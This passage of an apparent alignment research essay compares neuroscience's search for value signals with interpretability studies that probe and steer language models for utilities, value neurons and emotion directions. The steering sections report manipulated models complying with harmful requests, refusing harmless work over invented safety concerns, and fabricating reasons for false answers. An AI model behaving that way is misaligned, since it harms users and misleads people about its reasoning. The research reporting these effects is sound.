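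Other alignment researchers have argued for a similar conclusion on different grounds. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, described the aim of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He suspected that existing concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were too vague for anyone to point a powerful AI reliably at a chosen task. But he wanted better concepts mainly to build new, more transparent kinds of AI, because he expected systems built on the principles of 2018 to be too opaque to align.

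Paul Colognese and Jozdien apply the idea to the search for goals in neural networks. They define an internal objective as the criterion an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions that lead to its target outcome. They hope to list properties that every objective must have, so that a candidate lacking one can be ruled out, and properties that only objectives have, so that a candidate with one can be confirmed. Researchers could then scan a network for these properties. Part of this approach comes from John Wentworth, whose own plan also starts with the structure of the concepts that matter for alignment.

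Colognese and Jozdien claim only that understanding the target first is probably more efficient than working up from small circuits. They acknowledge that the properties they have so far are too weak to distinguish an objective from other information an agent uses to choose, such as its model of the world. By the standard of the first premise, they have a definition but not yet a formal theory.

Many people who study the inner workings of networks start with observations rather than formal theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to naturalists, who observe, form conjectures and try to refute them. On this view, researchers can look for goals without first having a theory of them. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a good reason to accept the second premise. Full access to a network's numbers is not enough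 to show how it works, because the variables that matter are generally not single neurons or parameters. Researchers have to posit these variables, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

The first premise is about history, so we can check it.

### A rat that kept coming back

In the early 1950s James Olds joined the psychologist Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, planning to study a midbrain system that helps control sleep. A group at Yale had just found that electrically stimulating one place in the brain made animals avoid whatever had brought on the stimulation. Olds also wanted to know whether animals might seek stimulation in other parts of the brain, according to his account reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*.

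He put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open box and pressed a button to deliver a quarter-second of weak current whenever it approached one corner. He more or less expected the rat to avoid that corner. Instead, according to a memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he noticed that it kept returning to where it had last received the current. The electrode had also missed its target. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that X-ray images suggested its tip was in or near the septal area, well in front of the midbrain.

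Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a pedal, and reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (1954). In later experiments of this kind, a rat that received no current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was in the way of the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. A rat that received current pressed it 200 times an hour or more.

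Olds and Milner had no formula for value, but they had some theory. Reinforcement was already central to how psychologists thought about learning, as Norgren (2015) points out in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. Without that concept, Olds might have seen the rat's return to the corner as a quirk of one animal. But drive-reduction theory, the leading theory of reward, would not have led him to expect it. In that theory, an animal finds something rewarding because it relieves a need or a discomfort. Olds later wrote that his finding had caused "at least a minor revolution" in the theory, because the rats worked to turn a stimulus on.

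### From stimulation to recording

Later researchers followed up the accident by mapping the places that animals would work to stimulate and testing which drugs changed this behaviour. Over the following decades, their results helped build a consensus that dopamine neurons play a crucial part in this behaviour. By the time theorists compared dopamine recordings with temporal-difference learning in the 1990s, people already had good reasons to connect dopamine with reward.

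The orbitofrontal cortex became a target in a similar way. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, first found places in the monkey brain where stimulation was rewarding. They then looked for neurons elsewhere that the stimulation activated, and asked whether their activity was related to the reward. They included the orbitofrontal cortex because earlier studies of degenerating nerve fibres had linked it to self-stimulation.

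Recordings from this period showed that orbitofrontal neurons respond to tastes and rewards. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, says these neurons seem at first sight to be food detectors, which signal which food is present. In later experiments, however, some neurons responded to an odour paired with a particular juice, but responded less once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. A pure food detector would have responded just as strongly, since the odour was the same. The neurons therefore seemed to reflect how much the animal wanted the juice, and researchers could discover this by comparing thirsty animals with full ones.

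That experiment needed no utility function, but it could not show whether a neuron's firing was proportional to value, or whether the neuron would fire as much for one drop of a good juice as for three drops of a worse one. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad needed the kind of trade-off economists study to ask those questions.

### Noticing, identifying and testing

Theory can lead someone to notice a signal, help them work out what it encodes, or suggest a test of that interpretation. The first premise combines these three roles, but the history looks different when we separate them.

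When a rat presses a pedal to stimulate its own brain, it shows that the current is reinforcing, but not what the stimulated neurons normally signal. Suppose the rat updates its estimate of what pressing is worth by half of each prediction error. If the current works like a reward of 1, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and levels off at 1. If the current instead forces an error of 1 on every press, whatever the rat expects, the estimate rises by 0.5 each time and never levels off. The rat would press eagerly at first in both cases, so someone without the learning rule would have little reason to distinguish them. The distinction matters for a proposal Dudhabhate and Costa mention, which explains dopamine's role in addiction by prediction errors that learning does not limit.

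The table shows where formal theory came in for six of the main discoveries.

| Discovery | Noticing the signal | Identifying what it encodes | Testing the identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places that rats work to stimulate | Accident | Informal idea of reinforcement | Pedal pressing |
| Orbitofrontal responses to food | Links to self-stimulation | Comparison of thirsty and full animals | Economic theory, later |
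| Dopamine bursts and dips | Research on movement | Learning theory | Learning theory and axioms |
| Parietal responses to gains and probabilities | Decision theory | Decision theory | Penalties, which the theory did not suggest |
| Offer value and chosen value | Economic theory | Economic theory | Economic theory and stimulation |
| Action values in the striatum | Learning theory | Learning theory | Checks for drift and for policy |

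The first premise is false for noticing, because in the first three rows people noticed something important without any formal theory of value. Dopamine is the clearest case. Before anyone compared dopamine responses with temporal-difference learning, Schultz's laboratory had recorded the burst at the cue, the lack of response to expected juice, and the dip when juice failed to come.

Formal theory helped identify what the signals represented. Schultz and colleagues might have reached the idea of a prediction error without it, but they needed a learning rule to explain why the response moved to the cue. Theory contributed even more to testing, because nobody would have asked whether the weights on past rewards fade in a particular way without a formula that predicted it.

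Theory can also make an identification look more secure than it is. In 1976 Jun Tanji and Edward Evarts trained monkeys to push or pull a handle. A first cue showed that one of the two movements would soon earn a drop of water, and a second cue showed which one. After the first cue, the neurons for pushing and the neurons for pulling both became weakly active. After the second, activity doubled in the neurons for the rewarded movement and fell to its resting level in the others. In 1997 Basso and Wurtz found a similar pattern with eye movements, where the activity for each possible target was weaker when there were more targets.

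Muehlhauser presents these experiments as cases in which neuroscientists "stumbled upon" neurons that encode expected utility. If a drop of water has a utility of 1, the expected utility of each eye movement is 1 with one target, 1/2 with two, 1/4 with four and 1/8 with eight, so the activity falls as expected utility falls. But the same pattern would appear if the monkey prepared every possible movement, and prepared each one less when there were more of them. These experiments varied the chance that a movement would be the right one, not the size of the reward. Platt and Glimcher had to vary the amount of juice separately, and even then attention remained a possible explanation.

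In *The Neuroscience of Desire*, another post from 2011, Muehlhauser gives almost the opposite history, in which neuroeconomics began when neuroscientists searched the brain for algorithms that behavioural economists had proposed. This account fits the table's row on offer value, which researchers were looking for, while the other fits the row on the dopamine signal, which they found by accident.

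The signals that researchers set out to find have not held up better than the others. Tests with penalties undermined the case for value signals in the parietal cortex, and slow drift in firing rates undermined much of the case for action-value neurons in the striatum. The dopamine pattern has lasted longest, although its interpretation is disputed. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but one plausible reason for the difference is that someone who searches a brain for a variable will probably find neurons that correlate with it. Schultz's laboratory was not searching for prediction errors, so it could not have selected its neurons or tasks to produce them. But the theorists knew the data when they built their model, which is why the later tests of timing and size mattered.

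### What theory hides

Barack argues that theories in this field change when researchers adopt a new computational hypothesis, a claim about which inputs a brain region turns into which outputs. On the food-detector hypothesis, orbitofrontal neurons turn the taste or smell of a food into a signal that the food is present. On the economic hypothesis, they combine the amount of a reward with its probability to compute the reward's expected value. A researcher who adopts the second hypothesis will treat choices between gambles as central evidence and may give less weight to tasks that don't seem to require this calculation.

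Barack's main example is monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. They are as good as healthy monkeys at learning which objects bring food, and they remember what they learned before the damage. Both findings count against the idea that the region stores values. Padoa-Schioppa has replied that value in economic choice need not be related to value in learning theory, and that the animals in his experiments had finished learning before they chose. The damage studies would then concern value in learning rather than value in economic choice.

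This reply could be correct, and experimenters can test it. But when Miller, Botvinick and Brody separated the two kinds of value in rats, orbitofrontal neurons mainly followed the value used for learning. The distinction reconciled the theory with the damage studies, but it also led to a prediction that failed in rats.

Supporters of the task-state theory have similarly revised their account in response to a conflicting result. Baxter and colleagues trained monkeys to choose pictures from one group four times in a row and then choose one from another group. Nothing on the screen showed which stage they had reached, so the monkeys had to keep track of a hidden state. Those with extensive orbitofrontal damage did as well as healthy ones. Knudsen and Wallis proposed that the region only sets or updates the values of states, while other areas represent the states themselves. Barack points out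 that this proposal overlooks the older finding that animals with orbitofrontal damage can still learn values for the first time.

Dopamine research has had the same problem. Experiments since the 1930s had shown that animals learn connections between events that bring no reward. Animals also learn more slowly about a cue they have already met many times without consequence, which Rescorla and Wagner's formula could not explain. Temporal-difference learning dealt only with a single number for reward, so these results had no obvious place in it. The evidence that Dudhabhate and Costa cite for dopamine's part in learning without reward dates from 2017 and later, at least twenty years after the theory took its standard form. Some of this delay was technical, since experimenters needed optogenetics to control dopamine neurons precisely.

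Dudhabhate and Costa also observe that dopamine signals mostly match simple temporal-difference learning in tasks that it can solve. Experimenters who chose tasks to suit the theory were therefore likely to confirm it. Dudhabhate and Costa suggest that the theory's influence encouraged people to assign one function to all dopamine neurons, which they would not have done for most other chemical messengers.

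But the same theory also made the exceptions visible. The slow rise of dopamine before an expected reward was surprising only because a formula predicted no response. The drawbacks of being guided by a theory are greatest when everyone uses the same one, and the tests that Jeong and colleagues designed around their retrospective account show how much a rival theory can help.

### Ideal choice or a learning rule

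Economic theory and learning theory also played different roles, contrary to what the first premise implies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms describe ideally consistent choice, which people and monkeys only partly achieve, whereas temporal-difference learning describes a procedure that updates a number at every moment.

The learning rule did more than economic theory to identify a signal, because it predicts when the signal should occur as well as how large it should be. The dopamine pattern of burst, silence and dip is unusual, and few other variables would produce it. Economic theory assigns each option a value but does not specify how or when a brain arrives at it. Many other things rise with an option's value, including attention and the urge to act, so a signal that tracks value could reflect one of those instead.

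Economists contributed a way of measuring. The juice experiments used certain amounts and derived the exchange rate from simple trade-offs, so they did not depend on expected utility theory. The monkeys' choices had to be consistent enough to give a stable rate, but they did not have to obey the independence axiom. Stauffer and colleagues did use gambles, and they took the form of the signal from learning theory and the scale for reward from economic theory.

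The learning rule also had a different origin, in experiments on animals such as Kamin's rats, although computer scientists later used it to train programs that played backgammon at master level. So the theory existed before researchers identified the dopamine signal, but it summarised much of what psychologists had seen over decades of watching what animals learn and fail to learn.

Soares's own examples from physics fit this order. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic effects using an intuition he could not put into mathematics, and James Clerk Maxwell wrote the equations after reading his work. Soares uses the story to show how much faster a field moves once someone has formalised its ideas, but it also shows that much discovery can come first. Soares did not propose waiting for a finished theory either, since MIRI's new research included building software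 to test its researchers' intuitions.

The most successful precedent for finding goals in neural networks is therefore a theory of learning that researchers built from behaviour, rather than a theory of ideal agents. MIRI's older research was closer to a theory of ideal agents, because MIRI tried to describe formally how an agent should reason about itself and a world larger than itself.

Even the successful search for value signals in the brain did not provide a theory of goals. Soares notes that evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who want ice cream and use birth control, so a system's goals can differ from whatever its training rewarded. Temporal-difference learning does not help with this, because it takes the reward $r$ as given and explains only how an agent learns to predict it. Schultz's laboratory could assume that thirsty monkeys want juice, but Stauffer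 and colleagues had to offer the monkeys gambles to measure how much they wanted it.

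## Has the same method found value signals in neural networks?

Some researchers now look for value signals in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much as Stauffer and colleagues did in monkeys' dopamine neurons. They offer a model pairs of tasks, use its choices to estimate a utility for each task, and look for those utilities among the numbers inside the network. Others have looked for the reward forecasts and prediction errors described by reinforcement learning theory.

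### Probes and steering

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. The network represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, called activations, and dozens of layers change the list in turn. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model that anyone can download, each list has 5,376 numbers. A researcher can record them all exactly and rerun the same input as often as necessary.

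A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations. If $x$ is the list of activations at one token, $w$ a list of weights and $b$ a constant, the probe's estimate of some quantity $\mu$ is

$$\hat\mu=w\cdot x+b.$$

The researcher chooses a quantity to look for, and a computer finds the weights on the network's activations that best predict it across many examples. With activations of 3 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −1, and no constant, the estimate is 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any numbers if there are few examples, so researchers judge it on examples they didn't use to fit it.

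A probe that predicts well on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the quantity, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also track something that merely correlates with the quantity, as many apparent action-value neurons in the striatum did.

Steering tests whether adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model runs changes what the model does. In the example, adding $w$ once changes the activations to 3.5 and 0 and raises the estimate from 0.5 to 1.75. The estimate has to rise because $w$ defines it, so only the model's behaviour is informative. This resembles passing a current through the orbitofrontal cortex, except that the researcher controls the change in every unit.

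### Utilities from a model's choices

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced a procedure for fitting utilities to a language model's choices, and later groups built on it. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes a common version, in which each option has an average utility $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for how much its utility varies from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ is then

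$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Suppose the bottom of the fraction is 1 for every pair. If a model picks task A over task B 84 per cent of the time, A's utility is 1 higher than B's. If it also picks B over C 84 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C about 98 per cent of the time. If it picked C over A more often than not, its preferences would be circular and no set of utilities could fit.

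This procedure uses inconsistency in choices, rather than gambles, to measure how much better one option is than another. A task chosen over another 60 per cent of the time counts as slightly better, and one chosen 98 per cent of the time counts as much better.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied the procedure to Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real ChatGPT requests, competition mathematics problems and harmful requests. The model saw two tasks at a time and chose which to complete.

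Gilg and colleagues then showed each model one task at a time and recorded its activations at the end of the request, before it had written anything. They fitted a linear probe to the utilities of 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to adjust the fitting, and tested the probe on the last 1,000. The probe's predictions correlated with the tasks' utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left one topic, such as coding or fiction, out of the fitting and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

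A probe could predict a model's choices by recognising what each task is about. If a model usually turns down harmful requests and likes writing stories, a probe that detects harm and stories will predict its choices without detecting anything like value. Orbitofrontal neurons that respond to the identity of a food present the same problem. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its content. The encoder had no access to the activations of Gemma or Qwen. The second probe predicted both models' choices less accurately than the first, and the gap widened on new topics, so the models' own activations contain information that helps predict their choices and that the encoder's output lacks.

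### The same task under a different preference

Another test is to change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same, as experimenters did when they let animals drink their fill of juice. Instructions can change a language model's preferences. For example, a model told to play a character, or persona, picks tasks that suit that character.

Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and wrote a compliant reply to each on the model's behalf. They recorded the probe's score at the end of each reply, first with no instructions and then after telling Gemma that it was a man who enjoys cruelty. The table gives the average score for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones.

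| Probe | Default assistant | "Evil" persona |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's probe reversed its ranking but the encoder's did not, even though both were given the same text. A different persona, an AI that believes it has experiences, narrowed the gap without reversing it, so not every persona causes the reversal.

The reversal appeared clearly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the request, and at both points in Qwen, the evil persona narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. Under instructions to always lie, the encoder's probe also reversed, switching from scoring true statements higher to scoring false ones higher.

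Smaller changes to the instructions gave more consistent evidence across the two models. When the researchers told a model that it adored or hated cheese, changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the last sentence, for example from being fascinated by talks on AI to finding them dull. Of 50 tasks, the one about the changed interest had the largest shift in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. The task's wording stayed the same in each comparison, but the biography's tone varied slightly because one version praised the subject and the other disparaged it.

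The probe also predicted other personas' utilities, though less well. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have predicted the evil persona's slightly worse than chance. The actual probe's predictions correlated weakly but positively with them, at 0.24. However, when the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights rather than describing it in the instructions, the assistant's probe failed, with a correlation of −0.10.

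### From 1 per cent to 99

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations on one task's words and subtracting it on the other's. The change was at most 6 per cent of the activations' usual size. Across 150 pairs of tasks, the probability that Gemma chose a given task went from about 1 per cent when they subtracted the direction on that task's words to about 99 per cent when they added it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose the strongest setting after looking at these 150 pairs, which somewhat favours the result, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the final increase in strength.

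Steering also worked under the other personas. With the evil persona, the researchers could make Gemma choose a harmless task over a harmful one by pushing for the harmless one. This is evidence against the direction representing obedience to the instructions, because pushing along it would then have favoured the harmful task whichever one they pushed for. In free conversation, pushing along the same direction made the evil persona more evil, while the default assistant's rating for evil stayed at the bottom of the scale.

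But the direction affected more than choices between tasks. Pushing along it throughout a conversation raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. At the positive extreme, Gemma also refused some ordinary work as beneath it, and at the negative extreme it refused harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns.

Steering largely failed on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the largest effect at any of six layers was about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, and raising the steering strength fortyfold did not help much. Yet the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Qwen sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and earlier work suggests that steering in a single direction has weaker effects in such models. Ten pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they show that a probe can predict utilities well and still be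 of little use for steering.

Even in Gemma, the direction is not the only one that predicts utilities, and the model can choose without it. After the researchers removed it from the activations, a new probe could predict utilities for new tasks on familiar topics almost as well as the first, but only the original direction worked well on unfamiliar topics. Deleting the direction while the model ran changed 1 to 2 per cent of Gemma's choices, whereas deleting a random direction changed 4 to 25 per cent. The network must have other ways to reach the same choice. Rats could likewise still choose between familiar pellets without the orbitofrontal cortex.

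In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma the same two tasks in both orders, then copied the activations at the end of one request into the other. Gemma switched to the other task in 57 per cent of 9,611 cases. In a smaller follow-up, it switched in about 84 per cent of cases when the two requests had the same tasks, and in about 31 per cent when they copied the activations into a request with two unrelated tasks. Some of what they copied was therefore closer to "pick the second one" than to the worth of a task. The layers where steering on the tasks' words worked best came before those where copying worked best, which fits the model evaluating the tasks before it chooses.

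The researchers used revealed preference theory to choose which quantity to look for and what scale to measure it on. The theory does not predict where in the network or at which token to find that quantity, so they found the best places by trying many.

### "Value" and "dopamine" neurons

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) takes its target, value, from reinforcement learning. Most of its experiments use models solving mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a partial solution is the chance that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there.

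To find this value in the activations, they used a small two-layer network as a probe, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a linear probe can. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, so its estimate at each token was trained to agree with its estimate at the next. Because this algorithm was part of the probe's training, the probe's success does not show that the language model uses the same algorithm.

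They then discarded the activations that the probe weighted least. With fewer than 1 per cent left, the probe still predicted about as well as before, and they called the remaining ones "value neurons". A neuron here is one position in the list of activations.

Before the model started writing, the probe's predictions were modestly accurate. Given one problem that the model would solve and one that it wouldn't, the probe ranked them correctly 67 per cent of the time on average across four models and two sets of problems. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and ranking by question length was right 62 per cent of the time. For the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both sets. The probe may therefore be partly detecting how hard a question looks. At the end of the solution, its accuracy was mostly above 80 per cent.

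To estimate prediction errors, Xu and colleagues divided each solution into paragraphs. After each one, they had the model finish the solution several times and counted how often it succeeded. If a paragraph raises the success rate from 0.3 to 0.8, the prediction error is about 0.5. They trained another probe to predict these errors and called the activations it relied on most "dopamine neurons". One of them peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

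For errors larger than 0.3, the average correlation between predicted and measured errors across the layers of one model was only 0.28. Including errors as small as 0.1 lowered it to 0.15. The best layers were more useful. When the researchers used a dopamine probe to pick the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, three models solved an average of 72 per cent of the problems, compared with 66 per cent when the choice was random.

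The most striking result came from setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, which normally solved 75.2 per cent of the problems.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Neurons from a next-token probe zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |

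The next-token probe had the same design as the value probe but no connection to reward. Zeroing neurons chosen by two standard measures of importance reduced accuracy more than zeroing random neurons, but average accuracy was still 71.6 and 65.8 per cent. Zeroing value neurons in layer 2 also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests, but changed scores on two factual recall tests by less than 4 points.

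These controls rule out the possibility that removing any 1 per cent of neurons would have the same effect, but they do not show that the model lost its ability to estimate value. A model that can no longer estimate its chance of success might stop checking doubtful steps, but that would not obviously make it fail almost every problem. An accuracy of 1.2 per cent looks more like general damage to reasoning, which would reduce accuracy whatever the neurons represent.

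Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on other solutions from the same model might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. They tested several known kinds of outsized or influential activations in layer 2 and found that zeroing those did much less harm than zeroing the selected neurons. They leave a fuller check to later work.

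"Reward" here means a correct answer as judged by the experimenter, so a value neuron is closer to a measure of confidence than of what the model prefers. A tutor can estimate a student's chance of passing an exam without wanting the student to pass. The model also had similar neurons before it was trained with rewards. Of the neurons in the top 1 per cent of either the original model or a version trained with rewards, 28 to 29 per cent were in the top 1 per cent of both, compared with 0.5 per cent expected by chance.

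### Learning from points in a prompt

The earlier paper *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) used a reward closer to the juice given to monkeys. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, played a game for points. In each round, it chose left or right to reach one of two intermediate states, then chose left or right again to collect points. Its weights did not change during the game, so it could improve only by using the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. It often found the best strategy.

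As in model-based studies of people, the researchers fitted learning models to the choices. A model that took future points into account fitted better than one based only on the next step, and both fitted far better than one that just repeated earlier choices.

To find a matching signal, Demircan and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders learned their features without any information about prediction errors. The researchers then checked whether any feature tracked the error calculated from the fitted model. The best match, a feature in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the error, and its activation jumped when the rules of the game changed without warning.

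The highest correlation overstates the match because it was picked from many features. The interventions are better evidence. Switching off this feature made Llama play worse and less like the fitted learning model, while switching off the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the error did not make its play less like that model. But a feature unrelated to the game may do very little during it, so a better control would have been an equally active feature that tracked something else, such as surprise.

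In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of programs that were learning to cross a grid. Its predictions were less accurate when the researchers replaced the true rewards in its prompt with random ones, so it was using the rewards. Switching off four features that tracked the prediction error reduced its accuracy considerably, while switching off control features from the same layers had little effect.

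In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama had to predict the next name in a sequence generated by a random walk through a network of three communities. Temporal-difference learning can also estimate which names will come up later, and the error for that estimate correlated with a feature at 0.60. A simple measure of surprise at the next name correlated with features at 0.18 at most. Switching off the feature that best matched the error reduced accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. In this task, the same formula describes learning about structure, which some researchers now think dopamine also supports.

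Learning theory contributed more in this study than economic theory did in the study of task choices. It specified a quantity that should change at particular moments, and the third task compared that quantity with an alternative that made different predictions. But the theory describes how Llama learned to collect points it had been told to maximise, so it doesn't establish whether Llama had any preference for points outside the game.

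### Searches that began with less theory

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 175 statements, such as that abortion should be a legal option, and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most, without fitting a probe to any measure of value. In layer 28, this direction accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer.

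Steering along it also changed the model's judgements of whether news headlines were positive or negative. We would expect this if the model used a common currency, which Lu and colleagues cite as one possible design for a mind. But the direction also almost perfectly matched one that separated true from false statements about the order of letters in the alphabet (r = 0.995). When they steered the model towards a wrong answer, it often made up reasons for that answer. For example, it wrote that *i* comes before *h* to support the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary.

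They call the direction a "valence-assent axis" because it combines what is good with what is true. It might simply represent saying yes. The method could not separate approval from agreement, since the model expressed both in the same answers.

Fitting utilities does not automatically avoid this problem. The probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on choices between tasks also separated true statements from false ones. In some of those tests, the model was asked to say the statement, so an honest assistant might prefer the true ones. In Gemma, the preference reversed for a persona that lied compulsively. To tell whether the probe tracks truth or preference, an experimenter would need statements that the model accepts as true but would rather not say, much as experiments on monkeys used penalties to separate value from salience.

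Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 ordinary words for emotions and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each one. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They did not use a theory of value to predict these directions, yet the main dimension along which the directions differed correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, at 0.81 according to Williams.

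Some of these directions also predicted preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and summarised the choices with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to have higher scores (r = 0.71), while those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74). Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points would turn an even choice into a 77 per cent preference. Across 35 emotions, the directions that better predicted preferences also had larger effects on them when used for steering.

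*World Properties without World Models* (2026) casts doubt on part of this evidence. It reports that averages of fixed word vectors, which give a word the same numbers wherever it appears, can also identify the emotion in a text that never names it. A story about a desperate man contains words that often occur near "desperate", so word associations are nearly enough to identify the emotion. But they don't explain why steering changed Claude's choices. They also don't easily explain another test, in which the emotion directions responded to whether a user reported taking a safe or a dangerous dose of a painkiller, with nearly every other word unchanged.

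It is harder to tell whose emotion a direction represents. Williams points out that Claude used much the same directions for its own character, for the user and for people in stories. A direction that is active when anyone in a text is blissful can influence Claude's choices without representing what Claude values. Williams also argues that such experiments do not yet distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, judgements of value or role-play.

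So researchers found a direction that controls preferences without first defining preference mathematically. They still needed something like a utility scale to measure its effect, and they used Elo scores, which are numbers fitted to pairwise choices.

*Searching for Goals* describes a less successful search in a much smaller network, with about 5 million weights. The network plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which a character gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The researchers listed goals the agent might be pursuing at a given moment and trained linear probes to predict them from its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained directly on what the agent could see. For example, it is easy to guess what a character will do when it is short of food and standing next to a cow. Steering the network along the probes' directions did not make the agent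 pursue other goals.

The baseline was so accurate that a probe on the activations had little room to do better, so the comparison could not have revealed much even if the agent did represent goals. The failed steering is stronger evidence against a simple goal signal, but the researchers steered only along linear directions for the goals on their list.

The researchers had more success with the network's weights. They trained the agent further, rewarding it for only one thing, such as killing cows, and noted which weights changed most. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of those weights into the original agent made it about as good at the new task as the retrained one. They interpret this result cautiously, because the copied weights may only strengthen a reflex to attack nearby cows. Reinforcement learning let them produce a chosen behaviour, but it didn't give them a criterion for telling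 a goal from a collection of reflexes.

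## Where does the comparison between brains and networks fail?

Researchers copied weights from one Craftax agent into another, and nobody can do the equivalent with monkeys. Such differences make goals easier to find in networks than in brains in some ways and harder in others.

### Reading and editing everything

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies artificial networks, lists his advantages over neuroscientists. He can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons if he needs more data. He also knows the strength of every connection, whereas neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons connect at all. His colleagues elsewhere can study an identical copy of the network, so if one of them identifies a neuron as a car detector, anyone can check. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting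 neuron in a monkey can study it only briefly, because the electrode has to come out or the animal dies.

Interventions are also easier in networks than in brains. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares optogenetics in brains with activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a network's activations at a chosen place. Gilg and colleagues, for example, copied activations from one request into another.

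This access makes it more practical to search without a theory, by starting from the network's parts and working out what each does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) contrasts this approach with starting from a concept, such as value, and looking for parts that match it. Neuroeconomists mostly started from concepts, because they could record only a few neurons and had to know what to test them for.

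Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, which means adding and keeping only the remainder, as on a clock face. People might do this by carrying digits, but the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. The researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and a search for carrying would have missed it. Still, they could recognise the Fourier transform only because mathematicians had already defined it.

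The ease of searching a network also leads to more false matches. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8,192 activations each, or 655,360 numbers per token. If we tested every one of them against a meaningless variable at the 5 per cent threshold, about 33,000 would pass by chance. Demircan and colleagues give the number of comparisons as one reason for searching a sparse autoencoder's features instead. But researchers can easily collect new data from a network, so they can expose a false match much faster than in a monkey. A network also doesn't get tired or less thirsty, which removes one cause of the spurious action-value neurons in the striatum, though its activations may still change gradually over a long prompt.

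### No dopamine to follow

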